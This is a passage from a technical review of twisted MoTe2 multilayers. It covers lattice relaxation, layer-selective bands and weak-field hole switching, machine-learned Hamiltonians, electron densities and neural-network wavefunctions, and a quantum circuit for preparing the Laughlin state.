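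Other calculations also show the distortion concentrating near the twist. Qi, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *Chern-Selective multi-valley Flat Bands in Twisted Mono-Bilayer and Mono-Trilayer MoTe2*, relaxed a 1+3 stack at 3.89° with DFT and found much smaller displacements in the two outer layers than in the interface layers. One of those outer layers has 2H contacts on both faces, the arrangement missing from Fan's training data, so the result is a useful but rough check on the force field. It is rough because Qi's team added the outer layers to an already relaxed two-sheet stack, which may have favoured small displacements in those layers. *Moiré reconstruction at a twisted SrTiO3 interface* (2026) describes similar behaviour in strontium titanate, an oxide that is not made of loosely stacked sheets. In its machine-learned simulations, the atoms next to the twist shifted strongly, while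 the crystal several unit cells away stayed rigid.

Experimental evidence on the structure is indirect. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*Moiré-modulated Γ valley in twisted bilayer and twisted double-bilayer MoTe2*, 2025) used photoemission to measure 2+2 stacks, focusing on a deep band formed by tellurium orbitals that point from one sheet towards the next. The band splits in two, and the splitting shrinks as the sheets at the twisted contact move apart. The splitting was 586 ± 10 meV in an untwisted four-sheet crystal and 493 ± 15 meV at a 10° twist. Their calculations put the average distance between the facing tellurium planes at 3.21 Å without a twist, 3.51 Å at 4° and 3.56 Å at 10°. These results support the general picture of relaxation at the twist, but the measurement is not sensitive to how far each outer layer moves sideways.

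### Two separate groups of electrons

The momentum of an electron in a hexagonal crystal lies within a hexagonal cell. Physicists call the cell's centre Γ and its corners K and K′. In a single sheet of MoTe2, the valence band (the highest full band, where holes go) reaches its highest energy at the corners. Its top states have spin up at K and spin down at K′.

This link between spin and momentum controls how easily electrons move between sheets. In a 2H contact, the two sheets point in opposite directions, which swaps K and K′. An electron near K in one sheet therefore faces states of the opposite spin in the next. Hopping preserves both spin and momentum, so the electron has almost no states to hop into. At the R-type contact, the sheets point the same way, so the spins match and electrons hop easily.

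Fan and colleagues found this division in their 2+2 calculations. They scored each band from −1 (entirely in the outer layers) to +1 (entirely in the interface layers). At 2.88°, the top four bands all scored above 0.9 or below −0.9, so at least 95% of each band lies in one group of layers. The electrons in the two interface layers form a honeycomb pattern, as in a 1+1 stack. Those in each outer layer form a triangular pattern, with one site per moiré cell.

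The structural and electronic divisions have different causes, although the team presents them as parts of one stratification. The spin argument would apply even if no atom moved, so the electronic division does not depend on the accuracy of the force field. Relaxation matters more for the energies of the two groups, and therefore for which group receives the first holes.

The result is different when the sheets turn alternately clockwise and anticlockwise, so that every contact is twisted. *Fractional Chern insulators in alternating twisted multilayer MoTe2* (2026) considers such stacks. With no electric field and no sideways offset, a stack with an even number of sheets is mathematically equivalent to several two-sheet systems. *Electrically Programmable Correlated Topology and Magnetism in a Moiré Trilayer* (2026) used Fan's force field, trained on the 6.01° 1+2 data, to relax a three-sheet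 stack of this kind. The middle sheet has twisted contacts on both faces, another arrangement that the training stack lacked.

### How the band order changes with twist

At 2.88°, the highest valence band of the 2+2 stack belongs to the interface layers, so the first holes go there. As the twist angle decreases, the two outer-layer bands rise. At 2.65° they almost overlap with the first interface band, and at 2.28° they lie above it, separated by a clear gap.

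The change of order also changes the topology of the top bands. Between 2° and 3°, the first two interface bands each have a Chern number of 1 at K (and −1 at K′). The two outer-layer bands overlap and have a combined Chern number of zero. The first holes therefore enter a topological band at 2.88° but topologically ordinary bands at 2.28°.

The second interface band is only 3 meV wide at 2.65°. In 1+1 stacks, the second band is flattest near 2.0°. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Twist-angle transferable continuum model and second flat Chern band in twisted MoTe2*, explain the flattening in 1+1 stacks by a balance between the difference in an electron's potential energy between the two sheets and the strength of hopping between them, which become comparable as the twist decreases towards 2°. The second band interests theorists because calculations suggest that it could host non-Abelian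 anyons when half full.

A larger twist has two practical advantages. It shortens the moiré period from 10.1 nm at 2.0° to 7.6 nm at 2.65°, so the holes sit closer together and repel each other about a third more strongly. It also makes the period slightly less sensitive to errors in the twist, since an error of 0.1° changes the period by 4% instead of 5%. But the flat band in the 2+2 stack would be harder to reach. In a 1+1 stack, two holes per moiré cell fill the first band and the next ones enter the second. At 2.65° in the 2+2 stack, the outer-layer bands lie alongside the first interface band, so up to six holes per cell could go into those three bands before any reach the flat band.

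### Moving holes with a weak electric field

An electric field perpendicular to the stack raises the energy of some sheets and lowers that of others. Because the highest interface and outer-layer bands are so close in energy, a weak field can swap their order. Fan and colleagues calculated the effect at 2.88° with a simplified model fitted to their DFT bands. A field of 3.3 mV/nm, which creates an energy difference of 2.3 meV between neighbouring sheets, gave the two bands the same energy at one point in momentum space. A slightly stronger field raised the outer-layer band above the interface band.

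The team then increased the field on a stack with 0.4 holes per moiré cell and tracked the electric polarization per hole, which measures the holes' average distance from the middle of the stack. In weak fields, the polarization came mainly from holes in the interface layers. Its trend changed sharply at about 2.0 mV/nm, as holes began to move into an outer layer. This happens before the tops of the bands cross because holes already fill the interface band to some depth, and the outer-layer band only has to rise to that level.

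In a 1+1 stack, a field gradually shifts each hole's wavefunction from one sheet to the other. In the 2+2 stack, holes move from one group of layers to another, and the pattern changes from honeycomb to triangular. Fan and colleagues say this takes a field about a tenth as strong as in a 1+1 stack.

The calculation leaves out the repulsion between holes when filling the bands. That repulsion is much stronger than the 2.3 meV that separates the two groups, so a real device could need a quite different field.

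### A three-sheet device

The closest experiment so far, reported in *From fractional Chern insulators to topological electronic crystals in moiré MoTe2* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), used three sheets. The team built a device at Shanghai Jiao Tong University with a 1+1 region next to a 1+2 region. Both regions came from the same flake, so they had the same 3.7° twist.

At weak fields, the holes in the 1+2 region stayed in the two interface layers. Stronger fields in one direction pushed some of them into the outer layer. The team saw this in the reflected light, which shows which layers hold charge, and in oscillations of the electrical resistance in a magnetic field. They estimated from the threshold fields that moving a hole took about 8 meV at ν = −1/2, 6 meV at −2/3 and 3 meV at −1.

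These measurements support the idea that coupling across the 2H contact is weak and that holes can cross it with a few millielectronvolts of energy. The energy required is somewhat higher than Fan's 2.3 meV, as expected at a larger twist, although the stacks differ. It also fell as the number of holes rose, probably because holes repel each other, so moving one out of the interface layers relieves more repulsion when those layers are more crowded.

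Fan's switching field of 3.3 mV/nm is the field inside the stack, since multiplying it by the 0.7 nm between sheets gives the energy difference between neighbouring sheets, 2.3 meV. Experimenters usually quote the field they apply, which the material partly screens. In Liu and colleagues' device, each mV/nm of applied field changed that difference by only about 0.16 meV, so at that rate a 2.3 meV change would take about 14 mV/nm. Fan's team cites an experiment for the 1+1 comparison, so part of the tenfold advantage may come from comparing an internal field with an applied one.

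The outer layer also changed the state of the holes in the interface layers, even though it received none itself. Fan's calculations did not predict this effect. The 1+1 region showed the familiar fractional state at ν = −2/3. In the 1+2 region, the Hall resistance at −2/3 and at −1/2 was h/e², the value for a Chern number of 1, although the −2/3 state needed a magnetic field of about 0.5 tesla to reach it. Liu and colleagues interpret both states as electron crystals, in which the holes settle into a regular pattern that repeats over several moiré cells, with a whole number of holes in each repeat. A similar state near −0.53, which matches no simple fraction, remains unexplained.

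The team proposes that the cause is a slight distortion of the outer layer. The distortion repeats with the moiré period, so it adds a weak periodic potential to the layer beneath. In an exact diagonalization with 28 moiré cells, a potential of 1 meV was enough to turn the half-filled liquid into a crystal with a Chern number of 1. If the proposal is right, whether a fractional state survives can depend on the outer layer moving by only a few hundredths of an ångström.

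Fan and colleagues expect the outer layers to influence the interface bands through charge, magnetism and screening once the outer layers hold carriers. Their 2+2 stack may behave differently from a 1+2 stack because it has an outer layer on each side and its two interface layers are equivalent. Neither study calculated the 2+2 stack's fractional states, which remain an open question.

### Could extra sheets move the band top to Γ?

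Fan's account of the band order assumes that the first holes go to K and K′, but in many materials of this family, extra sheets move the top of the valence band to Γ. Electrons at Γ occupy molybdenum orbitals that point out of the plane and overlap well with those of the next sheet. The spin rule that blocks hopping at K does not apply there. Each added sheet therefore raises the energy of the Γ states but barely changes that of the K states.

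Qi and colleagues calculated how quickly the Γ bands approach K as layers are added to twisted MoTe2. The top of the Γ bands lies about 100 meV below K in a 1+1 stack, but only about 20 meV below in a 1+2 stack. In a 1+3 stack the two are level, and at a twist angle of 3.89° four bands lie within a 17 meV range, two from Γ and one each from K and K′. The Γ bands have a Chern number of zero.

| Stack | Γ relative to K, calculated | Γ relative to K, measured |
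|---|---|---|
| 1+1 | about 100 meV below | 110 meV below at 4° |
| Natural 2H pair | – | close to K |
| 1+2 | about 20 meV below | below, judging from the Hall effect |
| 1+3 | level | – |
| 2+2 | below the top four bands at 2.88° | order at the band top not reported |

Photoemission confirms the calculation for two sheets. Chen and colleagues found that K lies 0.11 eV above Γ in a 1+1 stack at 4°. *Visualizing Electronic Structure of Twisted Bilayer MoTe2 in Devices* (2025) also places the top of the valence band at K for a 4° device. *Non-monotonic band flattening near the magic angle of twisted bilayer MoTe2* (2025) reports it at K in single sheets, natural pairs and twisted pairs, with Γ closer to K in energy in the natural pair. For the 1+2 stack, Liu's team measured a quantized Hall resistance at ν = −1. This is good evidence that the first holes enter a K band, because a Γ band with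 a Chern number of zero would not produce it.

The 2+2 stack is harder to judge. It consists of two natural 2H pairs. Γ is already close to K in each pair, and hopping between the pairs should push the highest Γ states up further. But the top four bands in Fan's calculation at 2.88° all scored beyond ±0.9 on the team's scale. A Γ state would spread over both sheets of a 2H pair and score near zero, so the Γ bands lay below these four. The preprint's main text does not discuss the Γ bands or give their distance below the top four.

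DFT does not determine that distance precisely. Qi's team found that two DFT programs gave relative heights of Γ and K that differed by about 20 meV, nearly nine times the 2.3 meV on which the switching effect depends. If Γ were on top in a real 2+2 stack, the first holes would enter a band that has no Chern number and is spread over both the interface and outer layers. Fan's honeycomb band would lie beneath it, and a weak field would no longer cause the predicted switch.

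Chen and colleagues' photoemission study is the most direct measurement of a 2+2 stack. At a 4° twist, their maps show a large pocket of states around Γ, but these maps cover energies 1.4 eV and more below the reference energy, well below the top of the band. Chen and colleagues do not report whether Γ or K is higher at the top. A photoemission scan of the narrow energy range near the top, at twists between 2° and 3°, could show which is higher.

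### Prospects for low-power electronics

The University of Washington says quantum materials as a class "could find their way into future generations of energy-efficient electronics". Fan's preprint does not estimate the power use of any device, but two effects in twisted MoTe2 could in principle save energy.

A Chern insulator can carry current along its edges without resistance. Early fractional states in MoTe2 had substantial resistance along the sample, but *Observation of dissipationless fractional Chern insulator*, published in *Nature Physics* in January 2026, reports a two-sheet device in which this resistance vanished. The paper links the earlier resistance to imperfect samples. Even a perfect edge channel has a resistance of h/e², about 26,000 ohms, between the ordinary wires at its two ends, so a circuit made of such channels would still give off heat at the contacts.

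The weak switching field could also save energy. The energy needed to charge a transistor's gate grows with the square of the voltage, so a switch that works at a tenth of the voltage could use about a hundredth of the energy. However, the small energy gap that makes the 2+2 switch sensitive also makes it vulnerable to heat. The gap of 2.3 meV corresponds to a temperature of about 27 kelvin. At room temperature, the thermal energy is about 26 meV, so holes would spread over both groups of layers regardless of the field.

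The topological states need still lower temperatures. In one 1+1 device in *Twist-angle-dependent quantum phase diagrams in twisted bilayer MoTe2* (2026), the magnetism behind the integer Hall effect disappeared at about 4 kelvin. Liu and colleagues measured their electron crystals at 0.015 kelvin, and the state near −0.53 lost its exact Hall resistance above about 0.4 kelvin. Cooling a chip this far uses much more power than the chip gives off as heat, so these effects are more likely to suit equipment that is already cold, such as the control electronics of some quantum computers.

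The twist angle is another obstacle. The 2026 study of 1+1 devices found clear fractional states at 3.79° but only integer ones at 4.14°. In Fan's calculations, as the twist decreases from 2.88° to 2.65°, the outer-layer bands rise from below the first interface band to nearly level with it. Liu's team could set the twist to within about 0.1°, nearly half that 0.23° range. The position of the sheets may matter too. In *Sliding-and-gate tunable Chern number in twisted multilayer MoTe2*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues calculated that sliding the sheets of a twisted four-sheet stack sideways can change a Chern number from +1 to 0 and then to −1.

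Researchers still make these devices one at a time. Liu's team peeled flakes from a crystal, searched for one with both a single-sheet and a double-sheet area, cut it with the tip of an atomic force microscope, and stacked the pieces inside a nitrogen-filled box with less than 0.01 parts per million of oxygen and water. They measured the mobility of the holes in a part of the device 2.2 micrometres long and 1.2 micrometres wide.

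## Which steps machine learning replaced, and which it could

A program calculates how electrons behave in a twisted stack in four steps. It first relaxes the atoms, then calculates the bands as if each electron moved alone. Next, it condenses the bands into a continuum model, which replaces thousands of atoms with a smooth, repeating landscape described by a few numbers. Finally, it adds the repulsion between electrons and searches for the state they form together, and only at this step can fractional states appear.

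Fan and colleagues used machine learning only for the relaxation. They calculated the bands of the 2+2 stack with DFT, then used a continuum model fitted to those bands to calculate the response to an electric field. They did not try to model the interacting electrons.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Method in Fan's study | Learned alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation | starting positions of the atoms | relaxed positions | machine-learning force field | already in use |
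| Bands | relaxed positions | energies and wavefunctions of single electrons | DFT | a model that predicts the Hamiltonian or the electron density |
| Continuum model | bands | a few numbers | a fit to the DFT bands | little to gain, as fitting is cheap |
| Interacting electrons | continuum model plus repulsion | the state of all the electrons together | not attempted | neural-network wavefunction |

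Relaxation was a good step to replace first because it takes dozens or hundreds of force calculations, whereas finding the bands of a relaxed structure takes only one full DFT calculation. But a 2+2 cell at 2.28° has about 7,600 atoms, so even one calculation takes a lot of computing time, and surveying many angles and thicknesses would need a faster method.

Another group had already run the whole chain for two-sheet MoTe2. *Transfer learning relaxation, electronic structure and continuum model for twisted bilayer MoTe2* used machine learning for the relaxation and ended with simulations of interacting holes at ν = −1, −2/3 and −1/3.

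### Predicting the Hamiltonian

The slow loop in which DFT refines the electron density ends with a Hamiltonian, which for this purpose is a large table of numbers. Each entry links an orbital on one atom to an orbital on the same atom or a nearby one, and describes an electron's energy there or how easily it hops. The bands E(k) then follow from one equation:

H(k) c = E(k) S(k) c

Here c describes the electron's wavefunction, and S measures how much the orbitals overlap. A program can quickly compute S from the atomic positions.

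DeepH, a family of neural networks developed largely at Tsinghua University in Beijing, skips the loop. The network takes the type and position of each atom and returns the entries of H. The output is much larger than a force field's three numbers per atom. With the orbitals used in one MoTe2 study, a single pair of molybdenum and tellurium atoms has 1,064 entries, including spin. Rotating the crystal changes these entries according to a known rule, which the designers built into the network so that it would not have to learn the rule from examples. The prediction's computing time grows in proportion to the number of atoms.

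In that study, *Transfer learning electronic structure* (2025), Bao, Mao and colleagues trained a DeepH network for two-sheet MoTe2 in two stages. They began with 576 untwisted structures, which take little computation, then continued training on 48 small twisted cells with angles between 9° and 21°. The second stage roughly halved the average error per entry, to about 0.1 meV. Without it, the network got the shape of the bands wrong at 3.89° and 2.13°.

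Bao and colleagues describe their method as accurate to a millielectronvolt for "sub-million-atom" systems, but they checked its accuracy against DFT only for cells of up to 5,514 atoms, at twists down to 1.89°. The average error in the top three bands of those cells was about 1 meV or less. Their largest system, a ribbon at 0.88°, had 253,140 atoms and no DFT result to compare with. In a ribbon half that size, the edge channels matched the Chern numbers that the same network gave for a full sheet, but this only shows that the network's results are consistent with each other. The missing comparison matters because the network predicts that the top band's Chern number changes from 1 to 0 between 1.89° and 1.70°, just below the smallest twist checked against DFT.

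The network passed a harder test on strained sheets, although its training data included no sheets with the lopsided distortion that strain causes. It predicted that 1% strain at 2.05° would change the Chern number of the second band from 1 to 0, and DFT gave the same result.

In *DeepH-pack*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed that the result depends strongly on the training structures. For a two-sheet MoTe2 cell of 1,986 atoms, training on 304 small structures gave an average band error of 4.64 meV. The team then added 64 narrow strips in which one sheet was stretched relative to the other, so that the stacking varied along the strip as it does in a moiré pattern. The band error fell to 1.26 meV, although the average error per Hamiltonian entry fell only from 0.42 to 0.29 meV. A small average error in the Hamiltonian is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the bands, much as a small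 force error is a poor guide to the accuracy of the relaxed positions.

An error of about 1 meV would be barely small enough for the 2+2 stack, where the switching effect depends on 2.3 meV and the flat band is 3 meV wide. Li's team also left out spin-orbit coupling, the link between spin and momentum that stops holes from crossing a 2H contact. Bao's network includes it but covers only two sheets. A network for thicker stacks would need training structures with 2H contacts, as Fan's force field did.

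*AI4X Roadmap* (2025) points out that such a network also inherits the errors of the DFT it learned from. DFT is not precise enough to show whether the first holes in a 2+2 stack go to Γ or K, so the network could not show this either. The roadmap also notes that the work after the prediction often becomes the bottleneck. For the largest ribbon, Bao's team needed nearly 13 hours and more than two terabytes of memory to find just 50 energy levels.

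Learned Hamiltonians may be most valuable for materials that have no simple continuum model. In *Deep-learning Hamiltonian reveals twist-tunable flat bands and nonlinear photocurrents*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied DeepH to two twisted sheets of strontium titanate. The charge, spin and atomic positions in this material affect each other too strongly for a few parameters to describe. They trained DeepH on untwisted pairs of sheets and predicted bands for cells of up to 2,380 atoms. They kept the sheets a fixed 3.2 Å apart, but other simulations show strong relaxation at this interface, which could change the bands.

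### Predicting the electron density

Another approach is to predict the electron density and leave the rest to DFT. A program that starts with a good density can build the Hamiltonian once and solve for the bands without repeating the loop. It can also add spin-orbit coupling afterwards, or calculate electric fields, without further training of the machine learning model.

Lou, Lewis and Rossi (2026), in *Long-Range Machine Learning of Electron Density for Twisted Bilayer Moiré Materials*, used machine learning to predict electron density for five materials, including molybdenum disulphide (MoS2) but not MoTe2. They trained their models on small, untwisted pairs of sheets, offset sideways by different amounts. On twisted cells of more than 1,000 atoms, the best models had band errors of about 5 meV or less and ran 10 to 100 times faster than full DFT.

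Their results also show that a model can predict the density accurately and still get the bands wrong. In untwisted MoS2, a model that described only the atoms within 6 Å had a density error of 0.09%, but its bands were wrong by 330 meV. A model that also took distant atoms into account reduced these errors to 0.04% and 10 meV. In zirconium disulphide, the short-range model's density was slightly more accurate than the other model's, but its band error was four times as large. Lou and colleagues attribute the larger band errors to charge that shifts between the sheets and creates electric fields several nanometres long. This effect is weak in graphene, whose atoms are all carbon, and the short-range model worked well there.

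The same problem could affect learned Hamiltonians, which also rely on each atom's local surroundings. Lou and colleagues knew of no such method that gave reliable bands at twist angles below 5° for materials like MoS2. Bao's results for MoTe2 appear to be an exception, perhaps because training on twisted cells partly made up for the method's limited range.

Lou's team also combined two machine-learned steps, using a force field to relax twisted graphene and the density model to calculate its bands. At a twist angle of 1.05°, with 11,908 atoms per cell, the bands were off by about 15 meV on average, and the flat bands were more curved than in DFT.

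### What a continuum model leaves out

For two-sheet MoTe2, the usual continuum model describes a hole that moves through a periodic potential in each sheet and can hop between the sheets. One common version has four parameters: a potential depth of 11.2 meV, a hopping strength of 13.3 meV, an angle of −91° that sets the shape of the potential, and a hole mass of 0.62 electron masses. Lou and colleagues note that published parameter values for this family of materials vary substantially with the twist angle and the effect under study.

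Leaving a term out of a model can change the topology it predicts. Luskin, Geier and colleagues (2026) studied a sheet of tungsten diselenide on one of tungsten disulphide in *Relaxation-driven flat bands and topology in moiré transition metal dichalcogenide heterobilayers*. Earlier models ignored the strain that relaxation causes in the sheets, and gave bands with a Chern number of zero. This strain acts on the electrons like a magnetic field that varies from place to place. When Luskin's team included it, the third and fourth bands had Chern numbers of +1 and −1. A better force field would not have corrected the earlier models, because they had no term for the strain's effect on the electrons.

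### A neural network as a wavefunction

Once repulsion is included, the state of N holes is a function Ψ of all their positions at once. A neural-network wavefunction uses a network for this function, with the positions as input and an amplitude as output. Training it differs from training a force field because nobody has the correct answers for large systems, as *Large Electron Model* (2026) points out. Physicists rely instead on the variational principle:

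E(w) = ⟨Ψ|H|Ψ⟩ / ⟨Ψ|Ψ⟩ ≥ E₀

Here w is the network's adjustable parameters and E₀ is the true ground-state energy. No trial wavefunction can have an energy below E₀, so a lower energy is always closer to E₀. The program draws random arrangements of the holes with probability |Ψ|², estimates the average energy, adjusts w to lower it, and repeats.

In *Solving fractional electron states in twisted MoTe2 with deep neural network*, Luo, Zaklama and Fu (2025) designed a deep neural network for two-sheet MoTe2. Its output must change sign when two holes in the same sheet swap places. A determinant, a standard way of combining a square grid of numbers into one number, changes sign automatically if each row stands for an orbital and each column for a hole. In the simplest version, each number in the grid depends on the position of one hole, so the holes do not respond to each other's positions. Luo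 and colleagues made every number in the grid depend on the positions of all the holes.

The method starts with the waves of single holes in the continuum model. A small network then passes information between every pair of holes in two rounds. It uses the result to shift the coordinates at which it evaluates each hole's wave and to multiply the wave by a further factor. Each hole's wave can therefore depend on the positions of the other holes.

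The standard method for comparison is band-projected exact diagonalization, which restricts the holes to a few bands. It works poorly when the repulsion is larger than the gaps between bands, as in twisted MoTe2, because the repulsion mixes in bands the method leaves out. Adding bands quickly makes the calculation too large. Six holes in nine moiré cells have 84 possible arrangements in one band and about 8 million in five. Eighteen holes in 27 cells have 4.7 million arrangements in one band and about 100 trillion in two, before symmetry reduces the number.

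In the nine-cell case, at a 3.0° twist and ν = −2/3, the network reached a lower energy than exact diagonalization with one to five bands. At the stronger of two repulsion settings, its energy was about 6 meV per hole below the one-band result. On clusters of 25 to 28 cells, its energy was several meV per hole below the one-band result at all five fillings tested. *Topological Order in Neural Wavefunctions* (2025) reports the same pattern for three particles in nine cells, where the exact diagonalization energies approached the network's as the number of bands rose from one to three.

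These are improvements, but the five-band comparison covers only six holes, and on larger clusters the network was compared only with a crude method. An error of 0.1 meV per hole also adds up to 1.8 meV for 18 holes, similar to the measured energy gap of the −2/3 state, which is between 0.6 and 2 meV. A network could therefore get the energy almost right and still produce the wrong state.

To identify the states, Luo and colleagues examined correlations between the holes' positions in clusters of 36 and 49 cells at 2.6°. At ν = −1/3 they found the sharp peaks of a crystal. At −2/3 and −4/7 they found none, which fits a fractional liquid but does not prove that the state is one. They did not report a Hall conductance from the network.

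The crystal at −1/3 fits poorly with the optical measurements by Pan and colleagues, who favour a liquid. The network may not be the cause, because it solves whatever continuum model it is given, and this one has four fixed numbers and all spins aligned. *Large scale theoretical investigation of the phase diagram of twisted bilayer MoTe2* (2026) also reports both agreements and contradictions with experiments.

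Luskin's team linked all the steps, from DFT-based relaxation through the continuum model to a neural-network wavefunction for 18 particles. Above about 2.6°, relaxation increased the energy needed to add or remove a particle. Near 2° it made little difference, because the repulsion was much larger than the bandwidth. For some quantities, then, an accurate wavefunction matters more than accurate relaxation.

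### Competition for quantum computers

Luo's largest cluster held 28 holes in 49 cells. Even in a single band, those holes can be arranged in about 40 trillion ways, compared with 8,008 for the six electrons in Shen's experiment. Doubling the number of holes makes each training step take about 16 times as much computation, while doubling the whole system roughly squares the number of arrangements an exact method must handle.

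In *QERNEL*, Nazaryan and Fu (2026) modeled up to 150 electrons with two graphics processors. They also trained a single network, for up to 96 electrons, to cover a range of moiré potential depths, instead of retraining for each one. With it, they found an abrupt change from a liquid to an electron crystal. But their electrons moved in one sheet through a simple potential, and neither state was fractional, so the method may not reach 150 electrons for fractional states in MoTe2.

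Neural networks on ordinary computers are already being used on the strongly interacting problems that quantum computers are meant to solve, with far more than six electrons. A quantum computer that could handle systems too large for exact diagonalization would therefore not yet be ahead of them. It may be most useful as an independent check on their results. A network gives an upper limit on the energy but does not show how far below it the true value lies, and for large systems there is no exact result to check it against. Quantum circuits tuned to lower an energy, like Shen's, have the same limitation, but they build the state differently, so their errors may differ.

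## Turning the Laughlin state into a quantum circuit

Shen's team built a circuit that prepares the ground state of a textbook model, in which electrons move on the surface of a cylinder in a strong magnetic field perpendicular to that surface. To run the model on a quantum computer, the team had to represent the surface as a row of qubits, then find a sequence of gates short enough for a noisy machine.

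### From a cylinder to a row of qubits

On a cylinder, the orbitals of the lowest Landau level are rings around the circumference. With lengths measured in units of the magnetic length ℓ, orbital number j has the form

ψⱼ(x, y) ∝ exp(2πijy/L) · exp(−(x − 2πj/L)²/2)

Here x runs along the cylinder, y runs around it, and L is the circumference. The first factor gives the electron a momentum around the cylinder. The second confines it to a ring about one magnetic length wide, centred at x = 2πj/L. The momentum therefore fixes the position along the axis, and a single number j labels each orbital. This allows the two-dimensional surface to be treated as a one-dimensional chain of rings, with one qubit for each ring.

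As in a flat droplet, the number of orbitals for Nₑ electrons is N = 3Nₑ − 2, which gives 16 orbitals for six electrons. The cylinder's length is 2πN/L. With 16 orbitals and L = 10, the length is 10.05, about the same as the circumference.

The ground state has the properties of a two-dimensional liquid only when the cylinder's two dimensions are roughly equal, so Shen and colleagues tuned their circuit at L = 10. On a very thin cylinder, the rings lie far apart and the electrons freeze into the regular pattern 100100100…, a charge density wave. On a very wide one, the rings almost coincide and the electrons behave like a one-dimensional system.

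Theorists designed the repulsion in this model to act only on pairs of electrons whose wavefunction vanishes as the first power of the distance between them. Laughlin's wavefunction vanishes as the third power, so the repulsion does not affect it and its energy is exactly zero, the lowest possible. Real electrons repel each other at long range, so the Laughlin state only approximates their ground state.

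### Which interactions to keep

The repulsion can shift electrons between orbitals as well as raise their energy. Its strength for each process is

V_km = (16π²/L)(k² − m²) exp(−2π²(k² + m²)/L²)

Nakamura, Wang and Bergholtz (2011) explain the labels k and m in *Exactly Solvable Fermion Chain Describing a ν=1/3 Fractional Quantum Hall State*. Two electrons start k + m orbitals apart, and each hops m orbitals towards the other, so they end up k − m apart. The reverse process is equally strong. If m is zero, neither electron moves, and V_k0 is the energy of two electrons k orbitals apart.

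At L = 10, for example, the factor in front is 15.8. For V20, (k² − m²) is 4 and the exponential is 0.45, so V20 is about 29. The table lists the strongest terms in arbitrary energy units, along with their values for a thin cylinder and for a wider one that would suit twelve electrons.

| Term | Effect on a pair | L = 5 | L = 10 | L = 14.6 | Layer in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V10 | stays 1 apart | 14 | 13 | 10 | yes |
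| V20 | stays 2 apart | 5 | 29 | 30 | yes |
| V30 | stays 3 apart | 0.2 | 24 | 42 | yes |
| V21 | 3 apart to 1 apart | 2 | 18 | 20 | yes |
| V31 | 4 apart to 2 apart | 0.1 | 18 | 34 | yes |
| V40 | stays 4 apart | under 0.01 | 11 | 39 | no |
| V41 | 5 apart to 3 apart | under 0.01 | 8 | 34 | no |
| V32 | 5 apart to 1 apart | under 0.01 | 6 | 16 | no |
| V50 | stays 5 apart | under 0.01 | 3 | 27 | no |

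The full Hamiltonian has too many terms to build into a circuit, because their number grows as the cube of the number of orbitals. Shen's team therefore kept only the terms with k + m up to a chosen cutoff. For six electrons at L = 10, the ground state of the shortened Hamiltonian had a state fidelity with the exact Laughlin state of 0.8 for a cutoff of 3, 0.95 for 4, and almost 1 for 5. Below L = 7, all three cutoffs worked well.

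A cutoff at 3 fails because it allows only one kind of hop, which turns 1001 into 0110. The starting pattern for six electrons, 1001001001001001, contains five such groups. Neighbouring groups share an electron, so they cannot both contract. The hops can therefore reach only 13 of the 338 configurations that have the same number of electrons and the same centre of mass, the two quantities that every term conserves.

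Adding V31 makes many more configurations reachable. Suppose the first two electrons of 1001001001 move toward each other to give 0110001001. The second and third electrons are now four orbitals apart, and V31 can move them toward each other to give 0101010001, which the shorter-range model cannot reach.

The restriction also limits entanglement. In the Laughlin state, the entanglement across a cut around the cylinder grows in proportion to the circumference L. With the cutoff at 3, the entanglement soon stops growing. Nakamura and colleagues' exact solution of a model with this cutoff explains why, by showing that the entanglement entropy of a section with a cut at each end cannot exceed ln 4, however wide the cylinder. Shen's team found that a cutoff at 4 restores the steady growth.

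The team then dropped V40, although it is almost as strong as V10. They reasoned that V40 has little influence on the wavefunction because it moves no electrons and mainly shifts energies. This does not fully explain the choice, since V10, V20 and V30 also move no electrons, yet all have layers in the circuit. But the omission matters less because the team used the shortened Hamiltonian only to choose the circuit's layers. They then tuned those layers by minimizing the energy of the full Hamiltonian, which includes V40 and the longer-range terms.

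### An earlier circuit for thin cylinders

Six years earlier, Rahmani, Sung and colleagues (2020), in *Creating and manipulating a Laughlin-type ν=1/3 fractional quantum Hall state*, had designed a much shorter circuit by accepting the cutoff at 3. They started from Nakamura's exact solution, in which the ground state is

|Ψ⟩ ∝ ∏ⱼ (1 − t Sⱼ) |100100100…⟩, with t = √(V30/V10)

The operator Sⱼ contracts the group 1001 starting at orbital j. A quantum computer cannot apply the factors (1 − t Sⱼ) directly because its gates must preserve total probability, and these factors do not. Rahmani and colleagues replaced them with rotations that produce the same state.

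They divided the chain into blocks of three qubits. The middle qubit of a block is 1 if the block has contracted and 0 otherwise, so the circuit first works only on the middle qubits. It rotates the first one, then rotates each of the others only if the one before it is still 0. This enforces the rule that neighbouring blocks cannot both contract. A final set of gates sets the remaining qubits according to the values of the middle ones.

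The rotation angles need no trial and error. The last is arctan(−t), and each earlier one follows from its successor:

φₖ₋₁ = arctan(−t cos φₖ)

The circuit takes N/3 + 3 successive steps, or 11 for the 24-qubit system that the team studied numerically.

The weakness lies in the state the circuit prepares. At L = 7, close to the widest cylinder on which the underlying model is still accurate, Nakamura's formulas give an average of 0.64 electrons in every third orbital and 0.18 in each of the others, so the electrons still largely follow the frozen pattern. The density becomes even only at about L = 10.25, where the model no longer describes the Laughlin state quantitatively. Nakamura and colleagues say that their approach does not describe a genuine liquid, though it captures other important features. In *Preparation of Fractional Quantum Hall States on Quantum Computers*, Wu, Liu and colleagues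 (2026) likewise object that descriptions near the thin-cylinder limit do not faithfully reproduce long-range entanglement.

### Building the five layers

With V31 included, Shen's team had no exact formula to follow, so it used a Hamiltonian variational ansatz, a circuit whose layers copy the terms of a Hamiltonian. A computer tunes the circuit's few settings to lower the energy. Wecker, Hastings and Troyer (2015) proposed this type of circuit in *Towards Practical Quantum Variational Algorithms* as a shorter alternative to an older method, adiabatic preparation. The older method starts with a Hamiltonian whose ground state is easy to make and slowly changes it into the desired one. The system remains in its ground state if the energy gap stays open throughout, but on a quantum computer a slow change requires a long series of small steps. Wecker and colleagues kept the same kinds of steps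 but let each step's size vary freely, so that a few large steps could replace many small ones.

The frozen pattern is a good starting point because a few gates can make it and because it is related to the target. *Excitation and tunneling spectra of a fractional quantum Hall system* (2025) points to ample evidence that it changes continuously into the Laughlin state as a thin cylinder widens. Shen's circuit flips every third qubit to 1 and then applies five layers:

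|ψ⟩ = U20 U10 U31 U30 U21 |1001001…1001⟩

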